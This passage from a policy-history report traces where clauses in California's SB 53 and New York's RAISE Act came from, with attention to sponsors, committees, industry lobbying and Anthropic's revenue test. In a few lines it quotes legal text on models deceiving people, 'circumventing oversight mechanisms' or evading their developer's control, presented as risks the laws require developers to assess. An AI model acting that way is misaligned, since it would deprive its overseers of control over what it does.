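| 16 July | Added capability thresholds, audits from 2030, a $100 million revenue test, 24-hour reports of imminent dangers, and fines of up to $10 million |
| 29 August | Removed the audits and raised the revenue line to $500 million |
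| 5 September | Narrowed the definitions, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and capped fines at $1 million |

Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action were already sponsoring the bill in April, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The April version protected employees who reported a "critical risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody filed opposition in time for the committee's hearing, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May.

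The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill twice after it was expanded. The first analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (16 July 2025), reproduces the text with the committee's amendments marked, so readers can tell Wiener's clauses from the committee's. The second, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (11 September 2025), lists the later cuts. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a Transformer article from early September, helps date the first of those cuts to 29 August.

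The Assembly passed the final text on 12 September, by 57 votes to 7 according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported 45 to 7, before a roll call was available. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The July text of SB 53 required large developers to publish a "safety and security protocol", SB 1047's term for the same kind of document. The committee's staff also named SB 1047 as one of the bill's inspirations, so SB 1047 is the documented source of this duty. The duty's history goes back further, to Wiener's 2023 outline and to METR.

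Wiener's text of 8 July did not require developers to set capability thresholds, the most distinctive part of METR's original proposal. Two safety groups were sponsoring the bill by then, so the omission is some evidence that they did not just write this section as they wanted. The Assembly committee added thresholds a week later. In its July analysis, the committee's staff supported the change by quoting two company documents that the Working Group had cited. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had warned that its models were close to a high-risk threshold for biological threats. The staff concluded that thresholds were already "ubiquitous" and that outside experts could use them to check developers' claims.

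The threshold clause thus came to SB 53 from company practice, through the Working Group report and the committee's staff. METR had helped start that practice, but no public record shows a safety group asking for the clause in 2025. A sponsor may have suggested it to the staff privately.

The committee also restored a weaker version of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Developers would have had to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model that they controlled, but they would not have needed to have that ability. By September, the bill no longer included this disclosure requirement.

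The September amendments renamed the protocol a "frontier AI framework" and made it less detailed, but also strengthened it in places. They required developers to review the framework every year and describe their internal governance, and explicitly required them to "comply with" what they had published. No one has publicly claimed these additions.

### Clauses from the Working Group report

In July the Secure AI Project and its allies sent the Assembly committee a letter matching parts of the bill to recommendations in the Working Group report. They linked the transparency reports to the group's call for disclosure of tests before a model's release, and the incident reports to its proposal for an "adverse event reporting system". They also traced a single subsection, on a developer's reasons for releasing a model, to the report's passage about safety cases, which are structured arguments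 that a system is safe enough to use. Identifying the basis of one subsection suggests that the writers knew how Wiener's team had drafted it, since any supporter could have noticed only a general similarity.

The letter is weaker evidence than it looks. Wiener needed Newsom's signature, and Newsom had commissioned the report, so supporters would have credited the Working Group whether or not it was the real source. Encode AI (2025) credited both the Working Group and the companies' voluntary commitments in a press release on 9 July. The texts of the bill and the report are better evidence, and they match closely in three details.

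The clearest match concerns who the law covers. The report compared possible thresholds by "determination time, measurability, and external verifiability". Wiener's July text used the same three criteria in the same order. It would have required the attorney general to weigh how early a developer could tell whether the law covered it, how complex that determination was, and whether outsiders could check the answer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature, and the attorney general has no power to change them.

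SB 53's duty to assess models that a company uses internally is a second match with the Working Group's report. The Working Group warned that advanced systems might deceive people, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms", and noted that other high-risk industries have rules for internal use. SB 53 requires developers to assess the risks of internal use, including those from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The shared phrase is only three words, far too short for Wilkerson and colleagues' text-matching software, but it appears in both documents on the same narrow subject. The sponsors also wrote that this requirement directly mirrored the report. METR's 2023 proposal had already covered use by a company's own staff, so a safety group may have had the idea first.

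The third match is the channel for incident reports from the public. The Working Group recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 accepts both. The earlier SB 1047 would already have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours. In their analyses, staff gave no reason for the change to 15 days, but they explained why the committee added a 24-hour deadline for imminent dangers. They had compared SB 53 with the 72-hour rule in New York's bill and doubted that the attorney general was the right person to respond to an emergency.

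### Whistleblowers and false statements

The whistleblower clause was in the bill by March, so it did not originate in the Working Group's final report, which came out in June. Wiener said he took it from SB 1047. The group's draft was open for public comment in March, so the draft could still have influenced the clause's details.

SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers even if the company has broken no law. The sponsors argued for this in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in April. They wrote that a safety hazard in an established industry probably violates some existing rule, but that AI companies were almost unregulated. The Working Group's final report made much the same point two months later. The sponsors may have been the source of this protection, or they may have taken the idea from the Working Group's March draft.

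The final wording probably came from somewhere else, perhaps from existing whistleblower law. In September the drafters limited these reports to catastrophic risks that create a "specific and substantial" danger to the public. New York's general whistleblower law refers to "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", according to a later San Francisco Public Press article on SB 53's whistleblower rules. Employment lawyers in any industry would know the phrase.

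The ban on false statements grew out of the whistleblower section. In March the bill protected employees who reported that a developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed critical risk. The July version prohibited the statements themselves. The sponsors had defended the earlier version in their April letter, and in their July letter they did not tie the ban to any Working Group recommendation. The ban may have come from the sponsors, though Wiener's staff could easily have made the same change.

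### Anthropic's revenue test and the survival of CalCompute

Wiener's July text covered any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. According to the July analysis, that figure came from a proposal for transparency rules that Anthropic published on 7 July. Anthropic is therefore the documented source of the revenue test in its original form.

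The staff presented the test as a response to the Working Group's doubts about relying on computing power alone. But the group had also called general thresholds based on a company's properties "generally undesirable", as the trade associations pointed out in a letter that the September analysis reproduces. One of the group's reasons was that small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential models. The test Anthropic supplied therefore addressed one of the group's concerns by using a type of threshold the group had advised against.

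CalCompute came from SB 1047 and was in every version of SB 53. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action used her time at the September hearing to discuss CalCompute, and told the committee that this part of the bill had not changed since July.

Nobody appears to have tried to remove it. According to the CalMatters transcript, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan called it the one piece "we should all agree on", so Olle's group probably did not have to save it in 2025.

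### The clauses graded

| Clause in the final law | Earlier matching text | Best-supported source | Safety groups as a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 294 (2023), SB 1047 | SB 1047 (documented); the Assembly committee for thresholds (documented) | Probable for the original idea, through METR |
| Transparency report | Working Group report; companies' model cards | Working Group report (documented) | Possible |
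| Incident reporting | SB 1047 | SB 1047 for the duty (probable); Working Group report for public reports (documented) | Possible |
| Internal-use assessments | Working Group report | Working Group report (documented) | Possible |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047 | SB 1047 (documented) | Possible |
| False-statement ban | SB 53's March version | None established | Possible |
| Revenue test | Anthropic's July proposal | Anthropic, at $100 million (documented) | Unsupported |
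| CalCompute | SB 294 (2023), SB 1047 | SB 1047 (documented) | Unsupported |

Many clauses are graded "possible" because the sponsors had access to the drafters, but no one has produced an earlier text by the sponsors that matches a clause. A single email with draft language attached could raise several of these grades to "documented".

The table omits the EU AI Act, although the committee's staff named it as an inspiration alongside SB 1047 and the Working Group report. They were referring to how all three allow changes in who is covered. The Working Group had cited the Act as an example of this flexibility, so the idea may have reached California through the report. SB 53 didn't adopt the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the September amendments removed the attorney general's power to change the definitions, so little that is recognisably European was left in the bill.

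SB 1047 and the Working Group report are harder to separate as sources because Newsom created the group in response to the bill. Transformer observed that the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies he had just vetoed, apart from legal liability. An idea could have gone from SB 1047 into the report and then into SB 53. Details that appear in only one of the two are the most useful for tracing a clause. The protocol's original name and CalCompute point to SB 1047, while the criteria for updating the definitions point to the report.

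### Safety groups and the Working Group report

If safety advocates had shaped the report, they would also have shaped the clauses that came from it. Advocates are unlikely to have influenced the report through the group's three leaders. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that two of the leaders had opposed SB 1047 and that the third was more sympathetic.

Safety advocates may also have influenced SB 53 through public comments on the March draft. The Working Group summarised the comments on third-party evaluation, and the committee's staff quoted the summary. Commenters had warned that the field was immature, lacked standards and had trouble getting access to companies' models. The quoted passage doesn't include the commenters' names, so the warnings might have come from safety groups that test models or from companies that didn't want audits.

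Bengio and a researcher from the Center for Governance of AI both reviewed the draft, and either might have suggested the passage on deceptive systems. The Working Group could instead have taken the subject from published work such as the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led and which discusses loss of control at length.

Some evidence points to an academic source. The sponsors wrote that parts of SB 53's required protocol mirrored Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the report cites prominently. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, co-directs an AI institute at Stanford. Safety groups may be the source of some of the report's content, but no record ties them to a particular recommendation. Their clearest influence was indirect, because two of them had sponsored the bill that led Newsom to convene the group.

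Safety groups may also have helped the whole bill survive. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have blocked SB 53. Encode AI described itself as "instrumental" in rallying opposition, and counted five open letters representing more than 150 organisations. The ban failed by 99 votes to 1, according to Wiener. A margin that large suggests many others also opposed it, so Encode's contribution is hard to judge.

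### Fifty deaths or a hundred

SB 1047 referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. SB 53 originally set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, and the final law lowered it to more than 50. The lower threshold extends the definition of catastrophic risk to smaller disasters.

Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener at a hearing where the 100 came from, and said it seemed like a lot. The San Francisco Public Press reported the exchange and said the number was cut to 50 in the amendments of 5 September. But the committee's marked-up text of 16 July already replaces 100 with 50, so the change is documented as the committee's. Bauer-Kahan, its chair, is the most likely person to have wanted it, though the article doesn't date her question, so it isn't certain that she asked before the change was made. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, explained the figure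 only by saying, "We had to pick a number."

### What the trade associations asked for

On 27 August, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry. Two days later the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private whether bills may go forward, released SB 53 with amendments. More amendments followed on 5 September. The September analysis lists thirteen ways the bill had narrowed since July and gives the purpose as "to address opposition concerns".

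This shows that the opponents were the reason for the cuts in general. The best evidence connecting them to particular edits is a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations. The table compares their requests with the final text.

| Request in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Don't treat all large foundation models as frontier models | Covers only models above 10^26 operations |
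| Don't let the attorney general redefine who is covered | The Department of Technology only makes recommendations |
| Merge overlapping definitions of risk | Folds "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk" |
| Don't combine "single incident" with "scheme, or course of conduct" | Keeps only "single incident" |
| Exclude publicly available information | Excluded, if it is available in much the same form |
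| Require less detail in safety protocols | Developers describe how they "approach" each subject |
| Accept existing model cards as transparency reports | Accepted |
| Punish false statements only if intentional or reckless | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Allow 60 days to correct a violation | Not granted |

Some of these requests are common in lobbying on any bill, but the third and fourth are quite specific. Wiener's office also confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill unless he amended it and later signed a joint letter with the chamber. The trade associations are a probable source of most of the edits in the table, because they had access to the drafters and their matching text predates the edits.

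The exemption for public information also has a basis in the Working Group report, which urged policymakers to focus on risks beyond those of older technologies such as search engines. The industry associations quoted that passage in their letter. They seem to have used the report much as the sponsors did, to persuade Wiener to accept what they wanted.

The cuts probably did not come from the committee. In July its staff predicted that the bill would give "insight and scrutiny" into developers' work. In September they repeated the sentence but wrote "some insight and scrutiny", and they described the new penalties as much more lenient than SB 1047's.

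### The audits and the $500 million line

The committee, not the sponsors, had added audits to SB 53. Wiener's text of 8 July had none. The committee's staff noted that both SB 1047 and New York's bill required audits, and argued that nobody would let students "grade their own exams". This resembles the Future of Life Institute's 2024 line about homework, which the same committee's staff had probably read. The institute may have had some lasting influence on the staff's thinking, but the metaphor is too common to prove it.

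The trade associations' July letter can't have led to the removal of the audits, because the associations were responding to a version of the bill that no longer included them. The letter also doesn't account for the higher revenue threshold, since the associations objected to any test based on a company's size and were still complaining in September that the bill left out small developers.

According to a machine-written abstract of *How California struck a landmark law to rein in rogue AI* (DiFeliciantonio, 2025), Politico's account of the negotiations, both changes came from lobbying by large companies and venture capital groups. Investors in AI startups would have had a clear reason to want a higher threshold. But automatic summaries can be unclear about who did what, and this one names neither the lobbyists nor their contacts, so they are only a possible source of the changes. A Project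 Liberty newsletter quotes Politico on "behind-the-scenes blow-ups and last-minute interventions", which is consistent with the abstract but doesn't identify anyone.

Newsom's administration is the main alternative candidate for the source of the last amendments. At the September hearing, Wiener told the committee that he had worked "intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, also said the amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Both men supported the bill, but they spoke in public just before the vote, and the administration could easily have corrected a false account. The governor's office therefore had a documented role in the final package, but its role in any single edit is undocumented.

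Cost and bureaucratic resistance probably mattered too. The Department of Justice had estimated that its duties under the bill would cost about $2 million a year, and told legislators it couldn't absorb the expense. Under the final law, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services instead of the attorney general. Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that agencies often resist taking on a new law, and that choosing an agency for SB 53 had been "a process".

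OpenAI may have influenced another addition. On 11 August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the EU code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reported. The final law lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules on incidents that are at least as strict as California's. That provision is much narrower than Lehane's request and leaves out the EU code, so OpenAI is only a possible source.

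### Contractors, stolen weights and smaller fines

In July the bill protected contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members as well as ordinary employees. The final law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This narrowing went further than the trade associations had asked that month. They had objected to calling contractors employees but suggested covering both groups under the term "covered person".

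Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm that whistleblowers could do by revealing proprietary information. The companies, which he didn't name, are therefore a documented source of pressure for narrower protection. Gandhi also defended the narrower clause as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. Encode evidently accepted the cut and didn't fight for the broader clause to the end. The Signals Network, an early supporter that represents whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning", and the advocacy director of Oakland Privacy, another early supporter, was disappointed with it.

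The July version also required developers to report any theft of a model's weights or unauthorised access to them. Since 5 September the duty has applied only if the incident results in death or injury. Safety groups are very unlikely to have wanted this change. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told the San Francisco Public Press that someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said that a theft should be a "huge, huge red flag" before anyone is hurt. No company or trade association has publicly claimed the edit. The July letter had asked Wiener to remove "vague triggers" for incident reports, but theft of weights is not especially vague.

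The change in fines was more complicated than a cut from $10 million to $1 million. Under the committee's July text, the maximum depended on the violation:

- $10,000 for an unknowing violation that created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, with 30 days to correct a first one.
- $100,000 for a knowing violation without such a risk, or an unknowing violation with one.
- $1 million for a first knowing violation that created such a risk, and $10 million for later ones.

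The final law sets a single limit of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. This cut the largest possible fine by 90%, but it also raised the limit for a late document from $10,000 to $1 million and removed the 30 days. The trade associations complained in September that a company could now face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They clearly did not write the whole penalty section, although someone on their side may have asked for the lower maximum.

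### The missing names

Mebust said the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and that Anthropic had provided technical assistance. He did not say which clauses that assistance concerned, and it could have been anything from correcting a definition to proposing one of the cuts. Anthropic supported the final bill and had a lobbyist at the September hearing.

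When the San Francisco Public Press asked who was involved in individual edits, a spokesperson for Wiener replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details. The newspaper then requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee released an archive of letters to other committees but no direct communication with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that permits but does not require the legislature to withhold such records.

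The most useful missing documents may be the replies to letters that Wiener sent to several AI companies in July. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Politico reported at the time that Wiener had asked the companies for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill". The companies are free to publish their replies even if the legislature withholds them.

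## New York's RAISE Act: the bill that passed and the California text that replaced much of it

New York's RAISE Act started out close to California's vetoed SB 1047 and ended up close to SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. The legislature passed a narrower version in June. Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing all of it with California's wording, and legislators won back a few of their own provisions before she signed it.

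Bores, who has a master's degree in computer science, is the best-documented author of the first two texts. Safety groups campaigned for the bill, but none appears to have publicly claimed to have written any of it.

### Three texts and their dates

Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025, the Assembly passed the amending bill on 11 March 2026, and the amending bill became law on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The New York State Assembly's *A. 9449*, the companion to the Senate bill, moves the start of developers' duties to 1 January 2027.

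On a literal reading, the June text took effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, and was in force for eight days before Hochul signed the postponement. No one seems to have tried to enforce it.

The table compares the March bill (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the June text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the final law (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The last column shows SB 53.

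| | March 2025 | June 2025 | Final law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Same | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as final law |
| Harm covered | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Same as final law |
| Ban on unsafe releases | Yes | Yes | No | No |
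| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5%, then 15% of compute cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

### What the March bill took from SB 1047

SB 1047 and the March bill both required a "safety and security protocol" to prevent "critical harm" and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Both also required independent audits, protected whistleblowers and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) points out that Bores used the same thresholds as the final version of SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs.

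The penalties may also come from SB 1047. Bores's percentages, 5% and 15%, were half those in the early version of SB 1047, though he applied them to a developer's total compute spending instead of one model's development cost. Every later version of RAISE, including the final law, also triples the maximum for repeat violations, while SB 53 has a single limit. Tripling is common in law, so SB 1047 is only a possible source.

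Bores left parts of SB 1047 out of his bill. Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, reprinted from MIT Technology Review, describes an unpublished draft from shortly before Trump's January 2025 inauguration that had no new regulator, no public computing cluster and no requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. Bores said he had "focused a lot" on the feedback on SB 1047 and thought some of the criticism was in good faith. SB 1047 is the documented source of the bill's main ideas, and its critics probably prompted several of the omissions.

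The March bill added a clause covering any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model. Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Lapowsky's Transformer article on Hochul's rewrite, people familiar with the bill said the clause was meant to cover companies such as China's DeepSeek. The description of the earlier draft doesn't mention distillation, so Bores may have added the clause after DeepSeek became famous in January 2025.

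The origin of the harm threshold is less clear. SB 1047 had no number for deaths and used $500 million for damage, but Bores's unpublished draft already used 100 people and $1 billion. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 had the same two numbers by April 2025, and according to MultiState, Wiener first put language into that bill only in late February. California may therefore have taken the numbers from New York. Bores said in *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that legislators working on frontier AI bills in about six states shared a group text, through which the numbers could have passed. But someone advising both offices could also have suggested them, or two drafters could have chosen such round numbers independently.

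### Did Bores write the bill?

Bores said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* that he "did a first draft" in August 2024 and sent it to all the major developers. He collected their edits, wrote a second version in December, and received more edits on that version and on the bill he introduced in March. If the August date is right, he drafted the RAISE Act before Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September, so it did not begin as an attempt to revive that bill.

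"Copy, Paste, Legislate" found that legislators often claim authorship of texts they copied, so Bores's word alone is not enough. If he was the main author, he should also be able to explain the details, and the text should fit New York and his own experience.

Before entering politics, Bores worked in technology for almost a decade, including nearly five years at the data company Palantir. On a podcast, he explained the RAISE Act's definitions in detail and corrected the host, who thought the bill ignored models that companies use internally. The definition of "deploy" covered internal use because Bores thought more of the risk was moving there. He also explained the penalty of $10,000 for each employee who suffered retaliation. He wanted a higher figure, but $10,000 was standard in New York law, and legislators had resisted exceeding it in another bill. A model bill from an outside group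 would be less likely to contain a local figure that its sponsor considered too low.

Bores later presented a New York law as the model for the whole bill. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an op-ed in Transformer, he compared the bill to the state's data-security rules, which require companies to take reasonable precautions and notify the attorney general of breaches. The comparison fits the bill's structure, but SB 1047 had much the same structure, and Bores may have drawn the comparison to make the bill sound familiar to New Yorkers.

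In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores said the bill was prompted by AI companies' failure to live up to the spirit of their 2023 commitments to the White House. Gounardes has said less about the bill's origins. He told reporters that he and Bores had "carefully designed" it and that experts supported it, but he didn't name anyone who had advised them.

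In these accounts, neither man credits a safety group with any of the text, but this is only slight evidence that no group was involved. Opponents were portraying the bill as hostile to the technology industry, so Bores had good reason to talk about the companies he had consulted, whether or not a nonprofit had also helped him. New York's procedure also leaves less of a record than California's, since no official analysis lists Encode as a "source".

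The groups have made only modest claims about their own role. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies and is at most a borderline AI safety group, listed itself and Encode as supporters, along with the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Encode's Adam Billen spoke in favor of the bill when it passed, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 and was sponsoring SB 53, so it would have been well placed to help, but the evidence shows only that it supported the New York bill.

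The memo Bores filed with the bill shows how much he shared the safety groups' main worry. According to MultiState, it said the bill "just tries to reduce the chance" that AI "kills us all". People in the AI safety movement had been making this argument for years, and Bores could have picked it up from books, podcasts or friends without any organisation approaching him.

Bores is therefore the documented author of the March bill as a whole, although he adapted much of it from California's SB 1047. Individual clauses may have come from safety groups, mainly through their work on that bill.

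### What companies changed before June

Bores said on the podcast that he had accepted "probably 90%" of the edits that companies and industry associations had sent him. When he said this, the bill still included the audits and whistleblower protection, and the session had a little more than a month left. The legislature passed the bill without either of them. It also passed without clauses that would have stopped developers from shifting their liability by contract and let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable.

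Bores had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, and *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that those negotiations led to the removal of some provisions. The audits were probably among them, since they would have been one of the bill's most demanding requirements. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that his congressional campaign's AI plan proposed independent safety testing, so he evidently still liked the idea.

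The reason for dropping the whistleblower section is less clear. On the podcast, Bores had described it as a small addition to the state's existing protections, covering dangers that might not be illegal. That would have made it fairly easy to give up, but no one has publicly asked for the deletion or explained it.

The bill's rule on harm caused by other people also changed. Under the March text, a developer could be responsible for an outsider's misuse of its model if its activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The June text made responsibility harder to establish by requiring that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the outsider's conduct be foreseeable as a probable consequence, and that better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*,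 a letter published by the R Street Institute, had objected to holding developers liable for third-party misuse. The coalition may have prompted the change, but any company's lawyer would have raised the same objection.

The new penalties helped the biggest developers most by lowering the maximum they could face. For a first violation, a company that had spent $1 billion on training compute would have faced a maximum of $50 million under the March bill and $10 million under the June text. For a company that had spent $200 million, the maximum was the same under both.

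Some changes weakened the bill, but in June legislators added a requirement that developers test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user". SB 53 has almost the same phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk, but no one has said which state's drafters used it first.

The edits sent to Bores would show which companies asked for which changes, and some of the drafts probably survive. The file code printed on the bill ended in "07-5" in March and "15-5" in June. If the 07 and 15 are draft numbers, several versions between them have never been published.

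### Who wanted the California text

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Bores and Gounardes praised it in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) and compared it to their own bill. But they treated California's law as a minimum and wanted New York to go further.

Hochul's proposal came in the second week of December. The American Prospect reported it first, and Lapowsky and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) published similar accounts. All three relied on unnamed people who had reviewed the document. Some of those people may have talked to more than one reporter, so the accounts are not independent confirmations. The best evidence is City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025), which is based on the draft amendment its reporters obtained. The draft crossed out the entire bill and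 substituted SB 53 nearly word for word. Hochul's office is therefore the documented source of the substitution.

It is harder to say who persuaded Hochul. City & State reported that tech industry members had lobbied for New York to adopt the California law. Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, said on the record that matching California would create "a national standard". But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's language to SB 53's in earlier talks with lawmakers, and that Hochul's rewrite went further than the group had been pushing for. Other opponents, such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, had asked for a veto instead. The industry was probably one source of the pressure to match California, but no record shows that any company or association suggested replacing the whole text.

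Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. In the week of Hochul's proposal, the super PAC Leading the Future released an advertisement attacking Bores, who was running for Congress. One of Lapowsky's sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," but admitted this was a guess. Bores, for his part, had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions.

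Hochul also had a practical reason to want the California text. Trump was about to sign his order against state AI laws, and the usual complaint about such laws was that they would subject companies to a patchwork of rules. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes her signing statement, which described the result as a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states. If she wanted to sign something without annoying the industry or adding to the patchwork, she might well have chosen SB 53 on her own.

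Bores had made a similar argument. On the podcast, he said he had copied a California law exactly for an earlier bill on employees' inventions because companies dislike rules that vary by state, and that the technology industry had supported the bill. He also said that once one state had passed a frontier AI law, legislators could discuss how to make later ones the same, and he hoped New York would be first.

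### What New York kept and added

The final law's definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident are essentially the same as California's. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the safety framework requirements were "largely identical" and covered the same ten subjects, and that the transparency report requirements were almost as similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reached the same conclusion.

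By copying SB 53, New York also adopted the results of California's negotiations. The framework section of New York's law mentions a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase from the Working Group report. The revenue test came from Anthropic's proposal, and the figure of 50 people came from a California Assembly committee. New York's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is already public, an exclusion California's trade associations had requested.

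City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) and the sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), describe the legislators' gains. The most important is the 72-hour deadline, which applies as soon as a developer has a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That clause is almost word for word the one in Bores's March bill.

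The deadline is stricter than California's, but it now applies to California's narrower list of incidents. For example, the June text would have required a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. Under the final law, the developer must report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.

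Legislators also made two small wording changes. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject in their frameworks, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. California's trade associations, which had asked for less detailed protocols, probably prompted the word "approach", so New York partly reversed an edit the industry had won in California. Gluck thinks the change of verb may make no practical difference.

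The biggest addition, found in neither the June text nor SB 53, is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. The office will receive incident reports, write rules and publish a yearly report, and it can consider requiring further disclosures. Large developers must pay for its work. They must also file a statement naming their main owners and renew it every two years, and they face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they fail to file.

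Bores's early draft had deliberately avoided creating a regulator, and Wiener had dropped one from SB 1047. The sponsors counted the office as a gain, and Gounardes singled it out when the deal was reached. But the office belongs to a department under Hochul's control, so her staff could have designed it, and no public record shows who proposed it.

| Part of the final law | Source of the wording | Who got it into the final deal | Safety groups as a source |
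|---|---|---|---|
| Main definitions, frameworks and transparency reports | SB 53 (documented) | Hochul (documented) | Possible, through SB 53 |
| 72-hour reports | Bores's bill (documented) | Legislators (documented) | Possible, through SB 1047 |
| "Handle" and "in detail" | None established | Legislators (documented) | Unsupported |
| Triple penalty for repeat violations | Bores's bill (probable) | Legislators (probable) | Possible, through SB 1047 |
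| Oversight office, fees and owners' statements | None established | None established | Unsupported |

### A defeat in partly familiar words

Encode backed the RAISE Act and co-sponsored SB 53, the California bill whose text replaced most of it. A program that looks for copied text would therefore match New York's final law to a bill with two safety groups among its three sponsors, which might lead someone to conclude that the groups had won in a second state.

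Governor Hochul's proposal removed the ban on unsafe releases, the strictest rule in the June text, and legislators failed to get it back. They also lost the compute-based test of which companies are covered. Under the revenue test that replaced it, a company can train a very powerful model and escape most of the duties until it earns enough money. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a well-funded company with no product to sell.

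The match is also weaker evidence that the wording came from the groups than their sponsorship suggests. They are only a possible source of most of the California clauses that New York copied, and some of the shared text sets limits that the bill's opponents had asked for.

The final law is much weaker than the June text, but it gives New York's attorney general the power to act against the same companies, which a veto would not have done. City & State's sources thought a veto was likely if Hochul refused to compromise. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and Hochul's first proposal, because large developers already had to follow those rules in California. That criticism applies less to the version she signed, which has a shorter deadline and its own regulator.

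## The EU code of practice: four drafts and the people who held the pen

The safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice has nine acknowledged authors, while many clauses in the California and New York laws have none. All nine put their names on every version, and at least one of them worked for an institute that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They published three drafts before the final text of July 2025, and in one draft they explained many of their changes. It is harder to find out whose ideas and complaints they were acting on than who wrote the chapter.

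### How the drafting worked

The AI Act required the European Commission's AI Office to arrange for a code of practice. The office chose independent experts to chair four working groups, then gave them legal advice and organisational support. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the safety chapter, on risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance.

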